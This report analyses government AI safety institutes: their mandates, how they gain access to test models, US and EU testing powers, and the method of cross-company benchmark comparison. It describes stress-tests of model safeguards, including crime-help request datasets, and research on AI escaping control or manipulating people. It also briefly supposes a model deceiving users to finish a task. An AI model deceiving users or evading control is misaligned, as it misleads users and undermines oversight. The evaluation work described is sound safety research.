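# Which AI safety research government institutes are well placed to do

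## What are government AI safety institutes, and how can we tell what they should work on?

A government AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and researches the risks they pose. The two best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a US centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Most institutes employ researchers, test models that companies give them access to, and report their findings to ministers and officials, but cannot order a company to do anything.

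The companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind ("developers" in this report), have their own safety teams, and universities and nonprofits study many of the same problems as the institutes. An institute therefore has to consider what these groups are doing when it chooses projects. Working on a very important problem can still be a poor use of its time if a company or university would have solved it anyway.

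### The UK institute

AISI traces its origin to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalled that the pace of development was "surprising even to them". According to the OECD, a government team called the Foundation Model Taskforce had been operating since April 2023. It later became the Frontier AI Taskforce.

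On 2 November 2023, as the first AI Safety Summit closed at Bletchley Park, the UK government made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute. Its announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, promised tests of new models before and after release. The institute was a research organisation from the start. It took over the taskforce's safety research and testing, while the search for public-sector uses of AI stayed with civil servants as policy work (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*).

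Its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), set out the institute's mandate that month in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and the institute had three jobs: testing advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. DSIT also said the institute would not be a regulator, certify any system as safe, or take any responsibility for a company's decision to release a model.

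The institute got its present name on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then science secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that "Safety" would become "Security". In a letter to a parliamentary committee chair ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that it would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This was narrower than DSIT's 2023 plan, which had included tests for biased outputs and for effects on democracy. But Kyle also wrote that dangers might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and AISI's programme is still broader than "security" suggests. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* covers AI systems that escape human control, AI that manipulates people, and strains that widespread AI use could put on society.

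AISI remains part of DSIT. Its directors in late 2026 are Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

### The US centre

The OECD describes AISI as the model for later institutes in the United States and elsewhere. The US institute is better described as AISI's contemporary, because the UK government's launch announcement already named a US AI Safety Institute as a partner.

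The US centre has had three names. It was the US AI Safety Institute until 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (ARI, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" (Hendrix, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, 2026). By 12 October, Reuters was using the centre's third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). CAISI is the most convenient name for the office at any date.

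CAISI is part of NIST, which is part of the Department of Commerce. The chain of command has become less clear. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

The latest renaming barely touched the mandate. The six tasks in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which dates from the 2025 change, reappear almost word for word in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre is to:

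- develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards;
- sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
- compare the abilities of American and adversary systems, and track the adoption of foreign ones;
- look for security holes, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
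- coordinate testing with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies;
- represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

AISI and CAISI overlap most on testing for weapons and cyberattack risks, but differ on much of the rest. CAISI has commercial and diplomatic duties that AISI lacks, and its list does not include research into making AI systems behave as intended, which AISI carries out and funds.

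### Institutes elsewhere

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries. The table shows five of them and the European Union's AI Office, which is often listed with them.

| Body | Start | Home at founding | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | Regulator |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency | Research and guidance |
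| Singapore AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Research |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory | Research |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024 | The federal industry ministry | Research, partly through outside academics |
| France's INESIA | 2025 | A partnership of existing state bodies | Research and testing |

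The EU AI Office is the only regulator in the table. It supervises compliance with the EU AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models, and the Commission can fine companies that break them. The others are closer to AISI in that they study, test and advise. Canada's institute is also abbreviated CAISI. Many of these bodies cooperate through a network that first met in San Francisco as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It too has dropped "safety" from its name, and NIST now lists it as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

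### What the institutes do all day

The institutes' core activity is evaluation, which means running structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its protections hold. One of AISI's tests for criminal misuse is typical. AISI and other parts of government wrote a set of requests for technical help with crimes, some openly harmful and some that could have an innocent purpose. They reworded and repeated the requests to build a large dataset, which they then used to test a range of models. A separate language model graded each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. If a model often gives substantial help, its training to refuse such requests is weak. AISI acknowledges that the test used only text, asked each question once, and measured whether the model complied rather than whether a criminal would have gained anything.

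Researchers run uplift studies to test whether an AI model would help people do dangerous tasks. They give participants such a task, or a harmless substitute, let some use the model and others only the internet, and compare the results.

Evaluations can easily underestimate a model's abilities. A model that fails a hacking task might pass with better instructions, more computing time or the right software tools. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation. AISI reports that its quick automated tests often miss the upper limit of a model's cybersecurity abilities, so it also has mixed teams of cyber and AI specialists test models by hand.

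In pre-release testing, an outside body evaluates a model before the public can use it, while the developer still has time to fix any problems found. AISI and CAISI get this early access mainly through voluntary agreements with developers.

Many tests examine a model's safeguards, the protections meant to stop it from helping with harmful requests. A safeguard might be training that makes the model refuse, or a separate program that monitors conversations for signs of misuse. Alignment research addresses the deeper problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. A model could have excellent safeguards against misuse and still be poorly aligned, for instance if it deceives users to finish a task.

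Access depends heavily on how a developer distributes its model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because the developer has published its weights, the trained numbers that determine how it responds. A university can therefore study such a model as freely as a government can. With a closed model, outsiders see only what the developer lets them see. Open-weight models are usually slightly behind the best closed ones. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

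For closed models, the main public record of a developer's own testing is the system card, which the developer writes and publishes with the model to report its tests and the model's risks. DSIT observed in 2023 that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the top companies, and that governments and other outsiders could not verify the results.

### Comparative advantage

Economists would divide this work by comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other valuable work by doing the task than anyone else would, even if someone else would do it better. This matters because a rich company with excellent researchers may be the best at nearly everything, and giving it every task it does best would leave its researchers with more than they can do. The idea is usually credited to David Ricardo, who used it in 1817 to explain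 why a country can gain by importing goods that it could make more cheaply itself.

In a hypothetical example, two teams can each write alignment papers or run cross-company tests, which compare models from several developers. Each team can spend its year on one kind of work or split the year between both.

| Team | Tests in a full year | Papers in a full year | Cost of one test |
|---|---|---|---|
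| Company | 8 | 16 | 2 papers |
| Institute | 6 | 3 | Half a paper |

The company is slightly better than the institute at testing and more than five times as good at writing papers. In the time each takes to run one test, the company could write two papers and the institute could write half of one.

Suppose each team splits its year evenly between tests and papers. The company produces 4 tests and 8 papers, and the institute produces 3 tests and 1.5 papers, for a total of 7 tests and 9.5 papers. If the institute instead spends the whole year testing, it produces 6 tests. The company can then run the one remaining test in an eighth of its year and write 14 papers in the rest. The total is still 7 tests, but with 14 papers instead of 9.5, even though neither team worked harder or became more skilled.

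The result depends on how many papers each organization gives up to run a test. If the institute doubled its output of both tests and papers, it would still give up half a paper for each test, and it should still test. If it improved only at papers and could write 12 a year, it would give up 2 papers for each test, the same as the company. Beyond 12, the institute should write papers and leave the testing to the company. Comparative advantage therefore depends partly on whom an institute hires, since recruiting a strong group of alignment researchers increases the number of papers it gives up for each test.

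### Where the idea falls short

The example depends on either team being free to do either job, which is doubtful for cross-company tests. A company team would need access to its rivals' unreleased models, and the rivals have good reason to refuse. DSIT noted that even when companies are willing to share, competition law and concerns about intellectual property can hinder them. The company team might therefore complete zero tests a year instead of eight, however good its staff are. DSIT also argued that only governments can run evaluations on national security issues, because the work requires "access to very sensitive knowledge". In such cases there is no trade-off to calculate, because nobody will do the work if a government doesn't.

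An institute can also lose access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI relies on developers' goodwill. They write that in September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and that AISI regained access only after 17 days.

The example also assumes that a test is worth the same whoever runs it, but a company's finding that its own model is safer than its competitors' would persuade few people, even if the work were flawless. And the two teams may not divide the work as the calculation shows they should, because nobody can assign the company its 14 papers. The company may spend the time on a product instead, or write the papers and keep them private.

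### Four questions for any project

These gaps suggest four questions to ask of a proposed research project before comparing costs.

1. Does it need state authority? Some projects depend on a legal power to demand information, or on a government's standing with companies that would not open their doors to one another.
2. Does it need secret information? A test of whether a model could help build a weapon is only as good as the testers' knowledge of what a weapon-builder would still be missing, and states keep much of that knowledge classified.
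3. Does it need independence from developers? DSIT wanted evaluations "independent of commercial pressures". This matters most when the result could embarrass a developer or delay a product, and less when other researchers can easily check the result for themselves.
4. Would nobody else pay for it? DSIT told the institute to focus on research that others in academia or industry cannot do or are not doing. This is the hardest question to answer, because it requires a guess about what companies, universities and charities would fund if the institute stayed away, and the answer can change within a year.

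A yes to any of these questions is a reason to seriously consider the project. If every answer is no, the institute should probably leave it to someone else. Testing whether an unreleased model gives useful help with a nerve agent gets a yes on secrecy and independence, and probably on funding. The case for studying bias in a popular chatbot is much weaker, since a university team can do it with ordinary accounts and a modest grant. A new technique for reading the internal workings of an open-weight model needs neither authority nor secrets, and other researchers can repeat the work on the same model, so the case for an institute doing it depends almost entirely on whether anyone else would fund it.

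People who accept this approach can still disagree about what an institute should do. AISI gives weight to solutions "best delivered by a government backed research organisation", and it both does alignment research and funds outside researchers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want AISI to work where it adds something unique, but they conclude that it should not become a research funder, partly because they see its technical staff as its most critical asset and already at risk of being overstretched. This comparative advantage argument applies even to projects that pass all four questions, because an institute will usually have more of them than its staff can take on.

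## On what authority do institutes test AI models?

AISI and CAISI need developers' permission to test unreleased models, and a company that refuses breaks no law. The EU AI Office has more authority because the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to demand access to a model. A government can also refuse to buy a model until someone independent has tested it.

### Voluntary agreements

CAISI's first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. They gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include every leading developer.

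On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more companies: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can evaluate models before their public release, assess them again afterwards, and do related research with the companies. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

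The government has already rewritten its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic once. A spokesperson said the partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. An MOU, or memorandum of understanding, usually records what the parties intend to do without creating enforceable duties. NIST said the new versions reflect the commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI Action Plan. Congress had no part in the change. A developer that disliked the terms could presumably ask for different ones or withdraw from the agreement.

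Less is public about the terms on which AISI tests models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have let it test models before release, and the UK government has signed memoranda with individual developers. The 2025 memorandum with OpenAI, for instance, includes a promise to share technical information with AISI but is not legally binding. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI relies on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this.

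Strictly speaking, an agreement of this kind does not oblige a developer to do anything. It is still useful because it settles practical matters in advance, such as confidentiality and which version of the model the testers receive, so nobody has to negotiate them in the weeks before a launch. But it does not cover companies that haven't signed. Meta, for example, was not among the five developers with announced CAISI agreements in May 2026.

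### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order meant to make voluntary testing more systematic. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to complete two tasks.

The agencies had to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

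Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer shares the model with those trusted partners, who might be operators of power grids or hospitals. News reports often describe the period as 30 days before release, but the public could get the model after the partners do.

The order doesn't name CAISI. The NSA makes the decision, and NIST's director is mentioned only as the person through whom the commerce secretary is consulted. The order also defines the models it covers entirely by their hacking ability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon would not be covered, and CAISI would have to rely on its own agreements to test it. The finished framework may be broader. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing people briefed on the framework, that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks,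 and excludes open models.

The administration has not published its AI testing framework, so outsiders cannot check it. A White House official told Axios that the framework was complete by the August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the arrangement. The benchmarks and the threshold are classified. The framework itself is not, but one official told reporters "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to The Next Web. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

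Secrecy is a practical problem for a voluntary scheme. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that companies left out of the briefings would not opt in because they knew too little about it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that the NSA has no outside check on its errors, because it both sets the standard and judges models against it. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, and that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

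Commentators disagree about how voluntary the arrangement is. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argued three days after the signing that the order had created the basic structure of a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. Adam Conner, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, instead calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Conner points to events in the weeks after the order. The Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, and on 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI held the broad launch until the administration approved it, which Axios reported on 8 July.

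Both can be right. The order creates no duty to submit a model for testing, and it expressly does not authorise any licensing requirement. But a developer that refuses has to guess how the government might use its other powers. This kind of pressure probably does lead developers to submit models, but it gives CAISI very little to rely on, because CAISI has no guaranteed testing period and no right to a particular version of the model.

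The administration has since added another voluntary document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed it on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), so it appears to be mainly about how companies supervise themselves.

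### Conditions on government purchasing

A government could bar its departments from buying an AI model until an institute has tested it. A developer that wanted a government contract would then have to cooperate, and the government would need no new power over companies that didn't want one.

CAISI already advises on federal purchasing. In March 2026 it signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the whole federal government. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) says that CAISI will help develop methods for evaluating the AI tools on USAi, a platform where agencies can try out and adopt them. The announcement mentions no duty on developers. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 comes closer to setting a condition for selling to the government. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs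 national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A seller that could not show this might lose the sale.

The same memorandum directs those agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. This weakens their bargaining position, because an agency that must adopt the best models quickly cannot easily refuse to buy from one of the few companies that make them.

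Purchasing conditions have other limits. They don't affect a company that has no interest in government contracts, and they apply to the product on offer, which may be months behind the model the developer is using internally. The buyer also cares mainly about whether a product suits its own offices, and a chatbot could pass that test and still give a stranger useful help with a cyberattack.

In the UK, Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help set testing requirements for AI used in critical national infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service would then certify private firms that meet them. This would create demand for British testing companies, but it would not give AISI any new right to see a model.

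### The EU's legal powers

The EU AI Act grants the strongest testing powers now in force. They cover general-purpose models, and the strictest rules apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations.

The powers, which are in Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act, become more forceful in steps:

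1. The Commission can demand the technical documents that the Act obliges developers to keep, along with any other information it needs to check compliance.
2. If that information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can demand access through the developer's ordinary software interface or by other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the work.
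3. The Commission can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. A developer that refuses access, or supplies misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers have had duties under these rules since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market before the rules began, developers have until August 2027 to comply. It is unclear whether the Commission has used its evaluation power yet. The Act does not require it to announce its requests to companies for information, so outsiders could easily miss the early steps of a case.

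The Act applies to developers anywhere in the world, but only once they place a model on the EU market, and it largely exempts earlier research and testing. The AI Office therefore has no general right to examine a model before release. AISI and CAISI have no legal powers, but they can examine models before release and do some of their most useful work at that stage.

### What new laws would add

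In its July briefing the Congressional Research Service set out the choice facing Congress: keep the voluntary approach, or require testing of some models before release. By early December 2026 members had put forward three major proposals that take the second course, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in what they add:

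| Proposal | Sponsor or status | Distinctive terms |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Requires government approval before release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Places government evaluators inside AI companies; makes developers liable for unintended actions of their models that harm others; allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

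The MONITOR Act would affect testers most when a model is released. A developer that needs approval has a strong reason to answer questions promptly, since an unfinished evaluation could delay its product. The SAFE AI Act might help earlier, because evaluators working inside a company could see models that it uses internally and has no immediate plan to sell. Neither the EU's powers nor a release rule would easily cover those models. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and several generations of models could appear in that time. The FRONTIER Act would let the government evaluate and block models but would set no binding federal standard for judging them, so much would depend on the regulator's judgment.

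A law could also restrain the government. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants public disclosure and court review of any such action. Developers have neither protection under a framework they cannot show to anyone else.

The UK has no equivalent law, although the government's July 2024 legislative programme promised to seek requirements for companies developing the most powerful models. The nearest recent development concerns the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that ministers planned amendments in October 2026 that would tighten the rules on reporting AI-related security breaches for companies that run critical national infrastructure. Officials would learn more about attacks on power or water suppliers, but AISI would gain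 no new right to test the models involved.

### How AISI lost access for 17 days

In September 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", and did not give it to the UK's AISI. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the president's cybersecurity office, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

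A senior US official gave Politico two reasons. The administration wanted to be sure American systems were secure before letting partners have the models, and it felt entitled to go first "because they're American companies". The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model.

The security argument makes some sense, but it is a better reason to delay a public launch than to keep a model from an ally's testers. If a new model is very good at finding holes in software, a government will want to repair its own systems before many other people can use the model. An ally's testers could have helped to find those holes. When NIST announced its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, it had planned to collaborate closely with the UK institute in giving the companies feedback on safety.

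British officials could not appeal to any rule in the unpublished framework. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. Two months later, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed as unresolved whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

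Anthropic said it was working with the US government to expand access to domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". It did not say that it objected to British testing. Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's directors, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Butcher attributes the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister. The 17 days run from the Politico story to the Telegraph story. Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1 when the Politico story appeared, so the interruption was probably longer.

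It is also unclear how much access AISI regained. According to Butcher, the US reinstated access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, makes the narrower claim that developers could now give the British government early access without coming into conflict with the administration. On that reading, the White House removed its objection and each developer could again decide for itself whether to give access.

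### Is goodwill enough?

An optimist could say that the system worked. AISI regained access after 17 days without a law or a court case, and the developers seem to have remained willing to provide it throughout. A gap that short matters little to an institute that spends several years researching each problem.

An interruption is much more serious for pre-release testing. The US framework allows up to 30 days with a model. If AISI had a similar period before a launch, a 17-day interruption would take up more than half of it, and the developer might release the model before the testers had finished.

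Even if AISI keeps the goodwill of every developer, it can lose access because of a decision in Washington that it has no say in. Its arrangements are with developers, but the White House was able to interrupt them with a request. Anthropic had particular reason to comply, after the government had forced it to withdraw two models in June.

A British statute would have helped AISI only a little. Laws like the EU AI Act apply to companies that offer a model in the territory, and Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. The EU's powers would probably not have covered the model either. If Anthropic had wanted to sell it in Britain and the law had required prior testing, the company would have faced contradictory demands from the British and American governments, and would most likely have postponed the British launch. The loss of British sales would then have given it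 a reason to argue AISI's case to the White House.

In the end a minister's lobbying seems to have restored access. This is an advantage of being part of a government, since a British university would have had far less influence in Washington. But lobbying is a slow and uncertain way to obtain each new model.

Defenders of voluntary access reasonably reply that compulsion would make testing slower and developers less open. The evidence on speed is strong. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its powers over general-purpose models until more than five years later. CAISI signed its first agreements within a year of the Bletchley summit and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. NIST says it drafted the newer agreements to be flexible enough for rapid changes in AI, which is hard to do in a statute.

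The argument about candour is also plausible. Good testing requires help from developers as well as access to their models. Their engineers may have to explain odd results or prepare a version of the model without its usual safeguards. A company facing a possible fine might have its lawyers approve every answer and supply only what the law requires. Companies can confide more easily in an institute that cannot punish them. This is a reason for caution about the three American proposals, which would put a regulator with the power to block models in the same department as CAISI.

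Outsiders cannot easily tell how candid the companies have been, because the agreements do not require anyone to publish the results. The voluntary system is also weakest where testing matters most, because a developer with a worrying model, or one racing a competitor to launch, has the strongest motive not to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns that the June order could leave gaps if major developers decline to join or if the review period is too short to find the risks.

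Governments can combine legal requirements with voluntary agreements. In 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, but both remain bound by the Act. A British law could similarly guarantee AISI a minimum period of access to any powerful model before its UK release, and leave matters such as engineering help to voluntary agreements.

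Such a law would protect AISI if a developer were reluctant to cooperate. AISI would also need the US to publish its criteria for trusted partners, and to include allied governments among those partners, in case the White House were reluctant.

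## What can be learned by testing rival companies' models side by side?

AISI and CAISI have agreements with several competing developers, so they can run the same test on models from all of them. Developers publish scores for nearly every model they release, often beside their rivals' scores. But those scores usually come from different experiments, so the comparison can mislead even when every number is accurate.

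### Why developers' own scores don't match up

Most published scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking them. Developers choose which benchmarks to report, and the choice can matter a great deal. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released the open-weight model V4 Pro in April 2026 with results that put it level with American models about two months old. When CAISI tested V4 Pro on benchmarks it had picked in advance, the model performed more like OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

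V4 Pro scored 90% on a well-known public set of graduate-level science questions, close to the 91% scored by Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Questions from public benchmarks can leak into a model's training data, and developers can tune their models to do well on them, but neither is likely with a test that developers have never seen.

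Scoring rules also differ. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, consists of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model earns credit for each step towards turning a flaw into a working attack. On its page for the model *GLM-5.3*, the Chinese developer Z.ai says it pooled results from three revisions and gave the model credit for anything achieved in any of them. Pooling can only raise a score. For example, a model that reaches a step in 30% of attempts has about a 66% chance of reaching it at least once in three independent attempts.

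The computing budget can matter even more. Testers usually limit it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research found that raising GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens increased the length of hacking tasks it could handle from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, measured by how long the tasks take a person. A developer could therefore test its own model with the larger budget, quote a rival's score from the smaller one, and appear far ahead even if the two models were identical.

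Developers also know how to get the best performance from their own models. For maths problems, Z.ai recommends a short prompt that asks GLM-5.2 for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without this prompt, maths scores were 5 to 10% lower, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

### How one tester holds the conditions fixed

A single tester can remove most of these differences, and CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 is an example. Z.ai released the model's weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded them, ran the model on its own cloud servers with the settings Z.ai recommends, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check the set-up.

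For tasks that require a model to act, such as writing and running code, CAISI gave every model the same agent software, the program that carries out a model's commands and returns the results. The software came from Inspect, AISI's free testing toolkit. CAISI also set a fixed limit on usage, which on PortBench was 1 million "weighted" tokens per model, a measure that fully counts what a model writes and gives less weight to what it reads.

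CAISI tested versions of the closed models (Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) without the programs that block suspicious requests, since a blocked request would look like a failure. Someone with an ordinary account couldn't have done the same.

The table shows some of the results. The ± figures are standard errors, so the 95% margin is roughly twice as wide.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
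|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attack code) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| PortBench (rewriting software) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school maths) | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 99.5 ± 0.5 |

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6. The maths test was too easy to separate the models. No single test could have ranked the American models reliably, since Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at writing attack code but probably a little behind it on hacking puzzles.

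CAISI combines many benchmarks into one figure using item response theory, a method that examiners developed for marking students. The method assumes that each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and that the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A model therefore has an even chance of success on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Because the method also estimates how hard each task is, CAISI can compare models that took partly different tests.

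CAISI scores models on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. In its DeepSeek evaluation, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800, so Opus 4.6's odds were about three times as high. On a task that Opus 4.6 would solve half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about a quarter of the time.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Governments are particularly interested in the lag between closed and open models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them or stop people from removing the safeguards. The lag is therefore roughly how long defenders have to prepare before anyone can use the abilities of today's best closed models without restrictions.

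An invented example shows how to measure it. Three models take the same test:

| Model | Release date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model A | 1 October | 40% |
| Closed model B | 1 February | 60% |
| Open model | 1 June | 55% |

The open model's score of 55% is three quarters of the way from A's to B's. A and B were released four months apart, so the best closed models would have reached 55% three months after A's release, around 1 January. The open model is therefore five months behind. If its true score could be 5 points higher or lower, the lag is between four and six months.

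Suppose a third closed model came out on 1 May and scored 85%. The open model would still be five months behind by this method, but it would also be 30 points behind the best model available. A lag in months measures how long ago closed models were at the same level, and can't be used to predict how long open models will take to catch up.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, used other organisations' data to put the lag at four to eight months. For its own tests, AISI plotted the best score so far in each field. Models went from completing apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 to completing some expert-level ones in 2025, and their success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% to over 40%. Those results are now a year old, but they show that a tester can measure progress by giving the same kinds of task to successive models from many companies.

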